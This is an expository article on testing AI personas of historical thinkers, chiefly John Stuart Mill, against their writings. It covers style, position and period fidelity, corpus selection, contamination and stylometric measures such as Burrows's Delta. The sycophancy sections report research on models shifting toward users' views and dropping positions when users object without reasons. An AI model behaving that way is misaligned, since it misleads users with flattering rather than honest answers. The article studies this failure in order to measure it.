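# Measuring how faithfully language models impersonate historical thinkers

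## What it means to impersonate a thinker faithfully

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats. In pre-training, developers set the program's billions of internal numbers by having it predict the next token across an enormous body of writing. They then train it on sample instructions paired with good responses, and usually also on examples where people have marked which of two answers they prefer. The resulting assistant answers questions, and does so in somebody else's voice if the user asks for one.

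A language model can produce a plausible Mill, Kant or Dennett on request because its training text includes so much writing by and about famous authors. The identity a model takes on, through instructions or training, is called its persona. Sounding right is a weak test of a persona because most listeners know the thinker only slightly. A firmer test is to check what the persona produces against the thinker's corpus, or collected writings.

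### Four ways of building a persona

The easiest method is prompting, which steers a model with instructions and sample texts without changing the model itself. A prompt can be as short as "Answer as John Stuart Mill", but researchers write longer ones. For *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) wrote prompts for 15 characters, ten of them historical figures such as Darwin, setting out each character's identity, era, manner of speaking and limits of knowledge. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, then stayed in character every time it was asked for its name, birthplace and occupation. It was less convincing in expressing the character's outlook. When it answered open-ended questions, such as a request for three thoughts on the nature of truth, a second model rated its replies an average of 59 out of 100 for being in character.

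A model that is only prompted to impersonate a thinker relies on what it learned about them in training. With retrieval, software also searches a database of the thinker's works for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. The system in *AI Founding Fathers* (2025) tags every passage with its author's name, so that a query about Alexander Hamilton's views returns only Hamilton's writings. A far larger system, Talk to TR, draws on roughly 300,000 records to power a life-size talking figure of Theodore Roosevelt at the Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library. In *The Living Library*, Wang, Ronchi Darre and colleagues (2026) value retrieval because it ties the figure's claims to real documents. The archive can't contain Roosevelt's views on events after his death in 1919, so when asked about them, the system looks in the archive for a historical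 parallel and answers from that. Whether Roosevelt would have accepted the parallel is a matter of judgement, and Wang and colleagues report lessons from running the exhibit, not a controlled test.

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a chosen body of text, such as the thinker's works. *Lighthouse* (2026), a study of a digital assistant for civil rights archives, contrasts fine-tuning, which changes the model, with retrieval, which changes the information the model receives when it answers. Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3, a model now several generations old, on the works of Daniel Dennett. Some personas are instead fine-tuned on text the thinker didn't write. Sturgeon and colleagues used 300 questions and answers per character, and another language model, Claude Sonnet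 4, wrote the answers. The judge's average score rose from 59 to about 87, but that score may measure how closely the persona matches one modern model's idea of Darwin, as recognised by another model.

All these methods begin with a model trained on text that runs nearly to the present. The remaining option is to train a new model only on old texts. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, did so with English writing from 1700 to 1913. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, borrow the word "vintage" for models of this kind. One such model was trained only on London texts from 1800 to 1875, nearly the span of Mill's life. A vintage model writes in the voice of a period, so anyone who wants Mill in particular must still prompt or fine-tune it.

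### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to shift its answers toward what the user appears to believe or want. It is a nuisance in any assistant, and it also makes a persona inaccurate, because a model that adopts every user's opinion while impersonating Mill no longer represents his views.

The usual explanation starts from the stage of training that uses human approval. Developers show people pairs of answers, record which they prefer, and fit a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score in line with those preferences. They then adjust the language model to favour high-scoring answers without moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of this step, in which the adjusted model gives answer y to prompt x with probability

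π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · e^(β·r(x, y))

Here π₀ is the probability before the adjustment, r is the reward score, and β is the strength of the training. The adjustment raises or lowers each answer's probability according to its score. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, those answers earn a higher r and become more common. They become rarer if correcting the user earns a higher score.

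Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreeing with a user's error above correcting it. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the language model's answer, and for each they generated 64 replies that went along with the error and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave agreement the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. The researchers then had a model draft several replies to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. Drafting more replies increased sycophancy on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and reduced it on the rest.

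Preference training can make models more sycophantic, but most sycophancy may come from elsewhere. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in three families of open models after each stage of training, on three benchmarks. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92 percent of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The benchmark closest to a conversation with a philosopher gives the model a user's biography and beliefs and asks it to choose between two positions in philosophy, politics or language research. After pre-training alone, models sided with the user about 72 percent of the time, and the finished models did so 92 to 94 percent of the time. In one family, the whole increase came during training on sample instructions.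 In another, more than half came during a last stage that rewards verifiably correct answers, which is hard to explain as models learning to flatter human raters.

Part of the dispute comes from conflating leaning toward a user's stated view with giving way when the user objects. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of models from five families on multiple-choice questions. Even models with only pre-training shifted toward B when the prompt included a claim such as "I think the answer is B", and they shifted more when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable speaker. But these models mostly kept an answer they had already given when the user merely objected to it. Every version with later training dropped its answer more often. Leaning toward the user's view therefore seems to come from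 ordinary text, while giving way in conversation seems to come from later training, of which approval training is only a part. The questions had right answers, so the result applies to a philosopher's opinions only by analogy.

### Mill and his corpus

John Stuart Mill (1806–73) was a British philosopher, economist and politician. He wrote on subjects including logic, epistemology, economics, political philosophy, ethics, metaphysics, religion and current affairs (Heydt, 2006, *John Stuart Mill (1806—1873)*). His father, James Mill, directed his education and oriented it toward reform. Coleridge, Carlyle and the French Saint-Simonians later moved him toward a radicalism that took more account of history and culture.

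The University of Toronto Press published Mill's *Collected Works* in 33 volumes between 1963 and 1991. Eleven had appeared by 1973, according to Kinzer's *The Making of J. S. Mill's Collected Works, and Its Aftermath*. All but the index volume are free to read online, according to Liberty Fund's *Mill, Collected Works, Table of Contents*. The variety of the writing matters as much as the amount. Liberty Fund's *A Guide to JS Mill Online* lists seven volumes of letters, four of newspaper writings, two of public and parliamentary speeches, and two of journals and debating speeches, in addition to the treatises and essays.

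Mill's writing suits testing in several ways. There is enough of it that a tester can keep some from the model as held-out text, used only to check the persona, and still have plenty to build the persona from. The tester can compare a persona's letter with Mill's real letters instead of with his treatise *A System of Logic*. Mill wrote in English, so a translator's habits don't affect the measurement, as they would with an English-speaking Kant. He also argued with people often, in Parliament, in debating societies and in a book against the philosopher William Hamilton, so there is a record of how he disagreed.

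Mill's fame is a drawback here because copies of *On Liberty* are all over the internet, and current models have almost certainly trained on it. Testers call this contamination. A model that has trained on the test material can recall an answer it was supposed to predict. There is also a legal problem, because Liberty Fund publishes the Toronto edition online under licence and nobody may reproduce it without the press's permission. A laboratory that wants to train on Mill's books without asking can use nineteenth-century printings, which are out of copyright.

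### One question and four answers

Suppose a user asks a Mill persona whether the state should ban the sale of alcohol. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill opposes such bans as an interference with the buyer's freedom.

The Mill persona might reply in long, balanced, heavily qualified Victorian sentences and conclude that the state should impose the ban. That answer has style fidelity, a close match to the thinker's measurable habits of writing. It would score well on stylometry, the measurement of style by counting features of text. Burrows's Delta, for instance, compares texts by how often common words occur, and the frequency of "the" and "of" hardly depends on which side a writer takes. Readers who know Mill's prose better than his politics might also accept the answer. But it fails on position fidelity, which is how often a persona takes the position the thinker took, or on the evidence would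 have taken. A tester can find the fault by comparing the conclusion with the passage in *On Liberty*.

The persona might instead oppose the ban, as Mill would, but do so in five bullet points after complimenting the user on a great question. This answer would pass a check on positions but fail a stylometric comparison with held-out samples of Mill's writing. How much that matters depends on the purpose. A student who wants the argument loses little, but a museum visitor who came to meet Mill loses more because the answer sounds like a chatbot.

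A subtler failure is an answer in good Victorian prose that opposes the ban on alcohol because Prohibition in the United States, from 1920 to 1933, enriched criminals. The conclusion matches Mill's, but the evidence dates from half a century after his death. Mill did have American evidence available, since *On Liberty* mentions the liquor law that Maine passed in 1851. The answer lacks period fidelity, the persona's adherence to the knowledge, language and assumptions available to the thinker. A check that records only whether the answer is "for" or "against" misses this error, so a tester also has to check whether the reasons rely on anything the thinker could not have known. Wang and colleagues likewise treat freedom from anachronism as a separate requirement from faithfulness to the historical record.

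Finally, the persona might give an answer that is right in style, period and position, and then abandon it when the user disagrees without giving a reason. For example, the user replies that most thoughtful people would support a ban, and the persona concedes, without any lapse in style, that perhaps they are right. A test that stops after one question cannot catch this. It can be measured as user-induced shift, which is the change in a persona's stated position caused only by a change in the opinion the user expresses. A tester asks the same question in separate conversations, with a user who favours the ban, one who opposes it and one who gives no opinion, and compares the answers. It matters that the user gives no reason, because Mill did change position in response to arguments, and a persona that no argument could move would also be unfaithful.

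Sturgeon and colleagues observed retreats of this kind. They had their fine-tuned personas assert beliefs that were respectable in the character's day but are now known to be false, then challenged them with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The Llama personas stood by these beliefs only 14.2 percent of the time, and often retracted them while still speaking in character. They defended claims that are true today 64.9 percent of the time, so some of the retreat seems to come from modern knowledge and not just deference to the user. A more intensive form of character training raised the defence of the outdated beliefs to about 62 percent, which suggests that the weakness depends on how developers build the persona. These results don't establish whether a persona would also retreat on a question like the alcohol ban, where no modern fact shows Mill to be wrong.

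Anyone who wants to trust such a persona faces two questions. Can a tester establish its fidelity against a corpus like Mill's, without relying on readers' impressions? And do current tests give any credit for disagreeing with a user where the thinker would have?

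## Which writings count as the thinker

Before scoring a persona of Mill, a tester has to decide which writings count as his. His *Collected Works* include a journal he kept at fourteen, speeches he gave as a member of Parliament, letters his stepdaughter wrote for him and a famous book that his wife may have partly written. The same persona can score well or badly depending on which writings the tester selects.

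### Changes of mind

Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951) is the usual example of a philosopher who rejected his own earlier work. In the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921) he held that a meaningful sentence pictures a possible state of affairs. In the posthumous *Philosophical Investigations* he looked instead at the many ways people use words, and in its preface he admitted to "grave mistakes" in the first book. A persona can't agree with both books, and specifying "late Wittgenstein" helps but still covers many years. According to the Wittgenstein Project, a website that publishes his writings, he described the *Investigations* as the result of sixteen years' work.

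Mill's reversal on the secret ballot is a narrower case and easier to date. At the time, British voters declared their choice in public, so a landlord could see how his tenants voted. In January 1837 Mill told Alexis de Tocqueville that when the government took up the ballot, reform would "have finally triumphed". Kinzer (2007), in *J.S. Mill Revisited*, reports that in the summer of 1848 Mill still backed a reform package that included the ballot, but in March 1853 he called it "a step backward instead of forward".

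Mill defended his change of position on the secret ballot in an 1859 pamphlet, *Thoughts on Parliamentary Reform*. He relied on a rule he shared with his father, that voting should be secret when other people's threats would push a voter toward a bad vote, and public when the voter's own selfishness would. Thirty years earlier the main danger had been coercion by landlords and employers, but he thought it was now selfishness. If his account is right, Mill revised his view of the facts and kept his principle, so a tester could accept the rule as his position at any date.

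Kinzer doubts this explanation. The general election of 1852 was one of the most corrupt of the age, and Kinzer judges that electoral conditions had changed far less than Mill had. Mill also dropped at least one argument, which he had once found "conclusive", that anyone fit to influence voters was fit to vote and so deserved the ballot's protection. By 1859 he thought this fallacious, and he opposed the ballot even for a country where everyone could vote. The conditional rule therefore captures only part of his view, and the question "What did Mill think of the ballot?" has no single correct answer unless it specifies a date.

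A persona of Mill in one period needs a scoring key from that period. A persona that averaged over his life, supporting the ballot in half its answers and opposing it in the other half, might match the proportions in the corpus, but it would be wrong half the time about Mill in either 1837 or 1859. An 1859 persona should also remember having supported the ballot, while an 1837 persona can't know that Mill will turn against it. A persona meant to cover his whole life should get credit for saying what he thought when, and why he changed. It's best to leave out questions about the ballot in the years between 1848 and 1853, since nobody knows exactly when he changed his mind.

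Some role-playing tests already take time into account, mostly for fictional characters. *TimeChara* (2024) places a character at one point in a story and checks whether the model stays consistent with that point. *ArcANE* (2026) has a language model write a scenario that could happen at any stage of a character's life, and a separate reference response for each stage. For Mill, a tester could replace those invented responses with dated documents.

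### Characters, pseudonyms and opponents

Plato wrote dialogues in which he never speaks, and scholars disagree about how far his Socrates speaks for him. Søren Kierkegaard published several books under pseudonyms, then acknowledged writing them and asked readers to attribute the opinions to the pseudonyms, not to him. In David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779), three characters debate whether the order of nature points to a designer. The narrator sides with Cleanthes, who says it does, but many readers think the sceptic Philo is closer to Hume. If a tester counts every line as the author's own opinion, Hume will appear both to accept and to reject the argument for a designer.

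Even Mill's plain prose has this problem on a small scale, because he stated his opponents' arguments fully before he answered them. In the 1859 pamphlet, he sets out the case for the ballot in one paragraph and rejects it in the next. Retrieval software that stores texts one paragraph at a time would file the first paragraph under Mill's name, and a persona could then present it as his opinion. The remedy is to label each passage with who holds the view as well as who wrote it. Who holds the view matters less for measuring style, since one person wrote all the words, although a skilled author may give each character a different style.

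### Who wrote *On Liberty*?

Mill's wife, Harriet Taylor Mill, died in 1858, the year before *On Liberty* came out under his name alone. In the dedication he wrote that it "belongs as much to her as to me". In letters, though, he referred to the essay as his own, and many scholars put the tribute down to grief.

In *Who Authored On Liberty?*, Schmidt-Petri, Schefczyk and Osburg (2022) labelled 273 texts as John Stuart Mill's, Harriet Taylor Mill's or joint, then used software to compare how often the texts used the most common words. As a whole, *On Liberty* was closest to *Considerations on Representative Government*, which Mill published in 1861. This suggests that he wrote *On Liberty*, but a comparison of whole books can miss a few pages by someone else.

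They therefore divided *On Liberty* into overlapping sections and had a program choose the likeliest of the three labels for each. To find a reliable program, they trained it on 80 or 90 percent of the labelled texts, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with 100 random splits. They tried 8,800 settings and reported six analyses. All six attributed part of chapter 3, on individuality, to Harriet Taylor Mill, though one did so only weakly. Chapter 2, on freedom of discussion, was the most clearly John Stuart Mill's. Several analyses found signs of joint writing in chapter 5.

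The programs recognised his texts much better than hers, so the results are better evidence that he did not write the whole book alone than of which sentences she wrote. There is also little text that is certainly hers, and most of the joint texts are newspaper articles, so the programs may label a passage "joint" partly because it reads like journalism.

The labels are open to dispute. The researchers treated most of Mill's *Principles of Political Economy* as joint work. A reader commenting on *"On Liberty" Now Officially Has Two Authors* (Daily Nous, 2026) objected that if Mill wrote the *Principles* alone, its resemblance to *On Liberty* is evidence of his authorship, not Harriet Taylor Mill's. The team has since repeated the analysis with the *Principles* labelled as his, and again without it. According to KIT's *On Liberty*, a page from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, where the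 team works, the new results confirm the old ones. Schmidt-Petri still described the stylometric evidence in the Daily Nous discussion as "not strictly speaking compelling", because it requires so many decisions. In March 2026 Hackett published the first edition of *On Liberty* to name both Mills as authors, with all three researchers among its editors.

She probably wrote some of the wording, but it is uncertain which parts. A cautious tester would sample Mill's style from chapter 2 and avoid chapters 3 and 5. All five chapters can still be used as evidence of his positions, because he published the book as his own and stood by it. Some of those positions may have been hers first. Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2024) quotes an early manuscript in which she claims for everyone "all personal freedom which does not interfere with the happiness of some other". That is close to the book's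 central principle, that society may use power against a person only to prevent harm to others.

Mill's late letters need the same treatment. By 1865 his stepdaughter, Helen Taylor, was writing many of them, according to *Mill's Later Letters* (Mineka and Lindley, 1972). Mill told one correspondent that it made "hardly any difference which of us puts them into words". That may be true of the opinions, but who wrote a letter does affect its function-word counts.

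### Translation and genre

Kant wrote his major works in German, so an English-speaking Kant persona has to take its style from a translator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ludwig Wittgenstein* lists two English versions of the *Tractatus*, which already differ in the first sentence. The world is "everything" that is the case in C. K. Ogden's version and "all" that is the case in the later one by Pears and McGuinness. Stylometry counts common words like these. Schmidt, Gorovaia and Yamshchikov (2024), in *Sui Generis*, tested language models on the authorship of Latin sermons, and their list of authors includes Origen and Basil of Caesarea, both in translations by Rufinus and therefore in his wording.

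A tester can have the Kant persona answer in German and compare its answers with Kant's German. Otherwise, the score measures fidelity to Kant in a particular translation. Translation preserves positions better than style, but technical terms can differ between versions. In Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*, for example, Ogden's translation uses "atomic fact" where a later one uses "state of affairs", and a marker working from a list of key terms could mistake one of these for an error.

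Authors also write differently in different genres. Suddaby and Ross (2023), in *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?*, compared the novel with the work of Mary Shelley and her husband Percy. They left out Percy's essays, which differed so much from his novels that including them made the attributions less accurate, and they gave his poetry a separate profile. Date may matter too, since the text closest to *Frankenstein* was *Valperga*, the next novel Mary Shelley published.

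Mill's answers to strangers are the fairest standard for a persona's replies because they are the closest thing he wrote to a chatbot's answers. Strangers asked his views on religion, logic, economics and women's rights, and so many wrote that he complained in 1850 that answering them properly would take all his time. His letters to friends are looser because, as he explained in 1869, in writing to people who agree with him "one takes many things for granted".

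Some of Mill's letters also misrepresent his opinions. In May 1833 he confessed to Thomas Carlyle, whose friendship he valued, that he had shown "something like a want of courage" by avoiding subjects on which they differed. Kinzer finds that he kept avoiding them for months afterwards. If a developer trains a persona on this correspondence, it may learn to hide Mill's disagreements, and a tester who uses the same letters as the standard will count that as fidelity.

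### Why holding out a chapter does not hide it

Leaving chapter 4 of *On Liberty* out of the fine-tuning data doesn't make it held-out text, because it was almost certainly in the underlying model's pre-training data. Mill's *Autobiography*, for example, has been free on Project Gutenberg since 2003. Schmidt and colleagues raise the same worry about authorship tests on English texts, and note that nobody outside the AI laboratories knows how much Latin the training data contains.

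Contamination affects some scores more than others. A persona that reproduces memorized passages from Mill will get a nearly perfect style score without having learned to write like him. If it has memorized that he opposed a ban on alcohol, its answer is correct but isn't evidence that it could infer his view on a question he never discussed.

Unpublished letters would avoid the problem, and Mineka and Lindley were certain in 1972 that more would turn up. But new finds are likely to be few and short, and may be about household matters. They also stop being secret once an editor puts them online. Newly edited manuscripts have the same weakness, and a tester must also check what the editor changed. Jonathan Bennett's online version of Mill's *Autobiography*, made for modern readers, marks his added words only with small dots, so if software strips out the dots, those words will look like Mill's.

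A model with a known cutoff date is more promising, and the publishing history of Mill's letters suits this approach. The first collected edition, by Hugh Elliot in 1910, had only 368 letters. The Toronto editors later assembled more than 1,800 from after 1848 alone, of which Elliot had printed about one in six. Luo and colleagues trained a model on English writing up to 1913, which could include Elliot's edition but not the letters first published in 1972. These include most of Mill's letters to the economist John Elliot Cairnes (Elliot printed five of 92) and to Thomas Hare, who campaigned for proportional representation (three of 41). Some of the letters Elliot left out had appeared earlier in newspapers or biographies, and a tester would have to remove those. The remaining letters also resemble a chat less, because they are mainly to friends, while Elliot mostly printed replies to strangers.

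### A split of Mill's works

A tester might want to use the 1913 model to build a persona of Mill at the end of 1864, before Helen Taylor took over much of his correspondence. The reference set records his positions and shows how much his style varies from letter to letter. The tester uses the tuning set to build the persona and the test set to judge the finished version once.

| Set | Writings |
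|---|---|
| Reference: positions | *Thoughts on Parliamentary Reform*, *On Liberty*, *Utilitarianism*, *Considerations on Representative Government* |
| Reference: style | Letters to the reformer Edwin Chadwick, 1859–64 |
| Tuning | *A System of Logic* and *Principles of Political Economy* in editions from before 1865; articles from 1853–64; letters from 1853–64 that Elliot printed, except those to people in the other sets |
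| Test | Letters before 1865 to Cairnes, Hare and the politician Henry Fawcett that first appeared in 1972 |
| Left out | Boyhood journal and early debating speeches; political journalism of the 1830s; the chapter of the *Principles* on the future of the labouring classes, which Mill credited to his wife; letters and speeches from 1865 on |

The letters are split by correspondent because Mill often returned to a subject with the same person, and a random split would divide a discussion between the tuning and test sets. The pamphlet and *Considerations on Representative Government* stay together because Mill reused part of his case against the ballot in the later book. The edition also matters because he revised the *Logic* and the *Principles* repeatedly. The 1913 model has probably read the works in the first row, so a good score against them may only reflect memorization. The test letters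 measure whether the persona can predict what Mill wrote to Hare about elections or to Cairnes about economics.

A current model may have been trained on the test letters, because the Toronto edition is online. A tester can give the model the first half of a letter and discard the letter if the model reproduces the rest. This check detects only word-for-word memorization, and a model that can't reproduce a letter may still have learned Mill's conclusions from it.

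## Measuring style by the frequencies of common words

The simplest way to compare the persona with the genuine Mill letters a tester has set aside is to check whether it uses ordinary words about as often as he did. Most of the evidence comes from function words, the common grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "but". People differ in how often they write these words, and the differences are steady enough to have helped settle disputes about authorship.

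### Why function words

Any text of reasonable length contains plenty of function words, so their frequencies are easy to estimate. Iakovlev and Littvay (2026), in *Detecting Authorship in Political Texts with Inductive Stylometry*, give two more reasons for relying on them: their frequencies depend comparatively little on topic, and writers find them hard to control. Mill would use "liberty" more in an essay on liberty than in a letter about the currency, but he needed "of" in both. A human forger could deliberately copy his long sentences and still struggle to match his rate of "but". This last reason is weaker when the imitator is a language model, which chooses every word from learned probabilities, so function words may be no harder for it to imitate than anything else.

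Iakovlev and Littvay checked the influence of topic on reports written for the US Congress by named analysts at the Congressional Research Service. On a scale where 1 means identical profiles, a report's average similarity was 0.83 to its own author's reports on other topics and 0.72 to other analysts' reports on the same topic. These figures come from counts of three-character sequences, which capture word endings and punctuation as well as short words, so they support the case for function words only indirectly. Iakovlev and Littvay also compared the 100 most common words, and again each analyst's reports resembled one another more than they resembled other analysts' reports.

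The approach goes back to the *Federalist Papers*, essays of 1787–88 in favour of the US Constitution. The authorship of twelve of them was disputed between Alexander Hamilton and James Madison. In 1963 the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace compared how often the two men used 70 function words, and attributed the twelve essays to Madison. Hamilton often wrote "upon", for example, and Madison hardly ever did.

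Few words clearly distinguish two writers, and relying on a single word can mislead. Savoy (2026), in *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts*, found that "the" makes up about 63 of every 1,000 words in Charles Dickens's *Oliver Twist* but 47 in his *The Mystery of Edwin Drood*. A statistical test on that word alone would suggest that the novels had different authors.

### Burrows's Delta

In 2002 John Burrows published a method, now known as Burrows's Delta, for combining the evidence from many words. Most attribution systems now learn from labelled examples instead, but Delta is still widely used, partly because its arithmetic is easy to follow.

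The tester starts with a reference set, a collection of texts by several authors, and lists its most frequent words. Savoy gives 50 to 500 as the usual number. For each text, the tester divides the number of times each word occurs by the length of the text. This gives a relative frequency, which the tester then standardizes:

zᵢ(A) = (pᵢ(A) − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Here pᵢ(A) is the relative frequency of word i in text A, μᵢ is the average frequency of that word across the reference set, and σᵢ is its standard deviation, a measure of how much the frequency varies from text to text. A z-score of 1 means that the text uses the word more than average by one standard deviation. The distance between texts A and B is the average difference between their z-scores, ignoring signs:

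Δ(A, B) = (1/n) · Σ |zᵢ(A) − zᵢ(B)|

where n is the number of words on the list and Σ adds up the differences for all of them. Two texts with identical frequencies have a distance of 0, and there is no upper limit. Without standardization, "the" would swamp the result, because its frequency can differ by more than the entire frequency of "but".

Subtracting one z-score from another cancels the average μᵢ and leaves |pᵢ(A) − pᵢ(B)| / σᵢ. A word therefore counts for more when its frequency varies little across the reference set, as Pronin and Kazartsev (2026) point out in *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics*. Dividing by σᵢ also makes the distance between a persona and Mill depend partly on which other authors the tester put in the set.

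To attribute a disputed text, a researcher calculates its distance from each candidate author and picks the nearest. Suddaby and Ross tested this on their collection of mostly nineteenth-century fiction by removing one work at a time and treating it as anonymous. Delta identified the right author for 96 percent of the works. Its one mistake was attributing Thomas Love Peacock's *Maid Marian* to Walter Scott. Shared subject matter may have caused the error, since *Maid Marian* is a Robin Hood story and the collection includes Scott's *Ivanhoe*, in which Robin Hood also appears.

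### A worked example

The numbers in this table are invented. They are occurrences per 1,000 words, with z-scores in brackets. The Mill profile combines many of his letters, and the second Mill sample consists of genuine letters not used in the profile.

| Word | Average | Standard deviation | Mill profile | Second Mill sample | Contemporary | Model's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60 | 6 | 63 (0.5) | 60 (0.0) | 54 (−1.0) | 66 (1.0) |
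| of | 36 | 4 | 42 (1.5) | 44 (2.0) | 34 (−0.5) | 40 (1.0) |
| but | 5 | 1 | 6 (1.0) | 6.5 (1.5) | 4.5 (−0.5) | 5 (0.0) |
| which | 7 | 2 | 10 (1.5) | 9 (1.0) | 6 (−0.5) | 8 (0.5) |

The model's z-scores differ from the Mill profile's by 0.5, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.0, so its distance from Mill is 3.0 / 4 = 0.75. Its distance from the contemporary is (2.0 + 1.5 + 0.5 + 1.0) / 4 = 1.25. If the text were anonymous and these were the only two candidates, Delta would attribute it to Mill.

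The differences for individual words are also useful. "But" and "which" account for two-thirds of the model's distance from Mill, and the model uses both too rarely, so a developer might check whether it qualifies its claims less than Mill did. Pronin and Kazartsev used the same kind of breakdown to compare Tolstoy with Dostoevsky, and found that words for "somehow" and "some sort of" were typical of Dostoevsky. A real calculation needs far more than four words. Laramée (2018) provides a free online lesson on doing it by computer.

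### Cosine Delta and Rank-Turbulence Delta

Cosine Delta uses the same z-scores but compares only their pattern. It treats each text's z-scores as an arrow in a space with one dimension per word, and measures the angle between the arrows:

Δcos(A, B) = 1 − Σ zᵢ(A)·zᵢ(B) / (‖z(A)‖ · ‖z(B)‖)

The length of an arrow, ‖z‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared z-scores. The distance is 0 when the arrows point the same way and 2 when they point in opposite directions. In the example, the model is 0.24 from the Mill profile and 1.88 from the contemporary's.

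According to Evert, Proisl and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding and explaining Delta measures for authorship attribution*, Cosine Delta is better at attribution because it divides by the lengths. They conclude that an author's identity lies more in the pattern of deviations across the common words than in the size of those deviations. Mill's habits may be stronger in one text than in another, but the angle stays much the same.

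That advantage becomes a weakness when measuring an imitation. Suppose a persona doubled each of Mill's deviations from the average, giving it z-scores of 1, 3, 2 and 3. Its prose would be a caricature of his, yet its Cosine Delta from Mill would be 0. Its Burrows's Delta would be 1.125, further from Mill than the model in the example. A tester who uses Cosine Delta should therefore also report Burrows's Delta.

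Rank-Turbulence Delta, which Pronin and Kazartsev introduced in 2026, compares the order of the words. The software ranks the words in each text by their standardized frequencies and adds up a difference for each word:

|1 / rᵢ(A)^α − 1 / rᵢ(B)^α|^(1/(α+1))

Here rᵢ(A) is the rank of word i in text A. The total is then rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The researcher chooses α, and a larger value gives more weight to the top-ranked words.

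Pronin and Kazartsev tested the measures on 639 Russian works by 89 authors, attributing each work to the author of its nearest neighbour. Rank-Turbulence Delta was about as accurate as Cosine Delta, and both were more accurate than Burrows's original Delta. They performed best with lists of 500 to 2,000 words. Results were similar on English, French and German novels, where the task was to group works by author.

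Lists that long include many words that are not function words. This may help in a study of novels, since writers have favourite verbs and adverbs as well as favourite conjunctions. In a test of a Mill persona, it means that topic affects the results again, because two letters about elections will share words such as "vote" and "member" whoever wrote them. One precaution is to have the persona answer the same correspondents on the same subjects as the genuine letters in the test set.

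### Turning a distance into a fidelity score

Attributing a text requires only ranking the candidate authors by distance. A tester judging a persona has to decide whether a distance of 0.75 is good, and can't tell from the number alone. The documentation for Fast Data Science's free *Fast Stylometry Python Library* describes raw Delta as hard to interpret and calibrates it on texts whose authors are known. In its example, *Sense and Sensibility* is 0.44 from Jane Austen's profile and 0.93 from the next nearest, Brontë's.

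The same idea works for a persona, with two baselines. The same-author baseline is the distance between the Mill profile and genuine writing by Mill that did not go into it. This is never 0, as the two Dickens novels illustrate. The contemporary baseline is the distance between the Mill profile and writing in the same genre by other people of his time. A simple score places the model between them:

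S = (D_other − D_model) / (D_other − D_same)

D_model is the model's distance from the Mill profile, D_same is the same-author baseline, and D_other is the contemporary baseline. A score of 1 means the model's writing is as close to the profile as Mill's own, 0 means it is as close as a contemporary's, and a negative score means it is further away than a contemporary's.

In the example, the second Mill sample differs from the profile by 0.5 on each word, so D_same is 0.50. The contemporary differs by 1.5, 2.0, 1.5 and 2.0, so D_other is 1.75. The model's score is (1.75 − 0.75) / (1.75 − 0.50) = 0.80. With Cosine Delta, the score from the same table is 0.90, so reports need to state which measure they used.

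A score as high as 0.80 may still be lower than any genuine sample of Mill's writing would get. If two more samples of his letters were at distances of 0.40 and 0.60 from the profile, they would score 1.08 and 0.92, and the model would fall below Mill's own range. It's therefore better to calculate the same-author baseline from many samples and report how many of them the model matches. A score well above 1 is suspicious, because a persona closer to the profile than Mill's own writing usually is may be reciting him.

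The baseline must come from writers of the thinker's own period. When Pronin and Kazartsev plotted their Russian texts by distance, works tended to group by date as well as by author. If the baseline came from modern writers, much of a persona's score would come just from sounding Victorian.

Suddaby and Ross's distances for *Frankenstein* illustrate the size of this effect. With a list of 100 words, Mary Shelley's other novels are 0.578 from *Frankenstein*. Those of her father, William Godwin, are 0.815 away, and those of Bram Stoker, who published *Dracula* in 1897, are 1.162 away. If a model wrote a tale in her style that was 0.65 from *Frankenstein*, it would score 0.70 with Godwin as the baseline and 0.88 with Stoker. Godwin is a demanding baseline because he educated her, but a model that gets closer to *Frankenstein* than Stoker does, but not closer than Godwin, may have learned little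 more than the prose of the period.

The score also becomes unreliable when the two baselines are close together, because the denominator approaches 0 and small chance variations produce huge changes in the score. This can happen when people write to a common standard. Iakovlev and Littvay could distinguish Donald Trump's scripted speeches from his improvised ones, but they could not identify the individual speechwriters. Before scoring a persona, a tester should check that the chosen measure reliably separates Mill's letters from those of his contemporaries. Otherwise, the score can't show whether the persona writes like Mill in particular.

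### How much the choices matter

Savoy mainly investigated whether the person who wrote the Gospel of Luke also wrote the Acts of the Apostles, an old question about the New Testament. Savoy ran Burrows's Delta on the Greek texts with eleven word lists, from 50 to 800 words long. In the first set of runs, Luke was always the nearest text to Acts, but the distance between them rose from 0.654 with 50 words to 0.794 with 800. Savoy therefore warns against comparing distances across lists of different lengths. The *Frankenstein* distances also depend on list length. With 500 words, Mary Shelley's other novels are 0.688 from *Frankenstein*, so the imaginary tale at 0.65 would now be closer to it than they are.

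The choice of texts affected the results more than the length of the word list. With all four gospels in the collection, Matthew was the nearest text to Luke at every list length. After Savoy removed Matthew and Mark, Acts was the nearest at every length. Removing them was reasonable because the three gospels share many passages almost word for word, and only about 35 percent of Luke is unique to it. Savoy concludes that one person wrote Luke and Acts, and a second method supported this.

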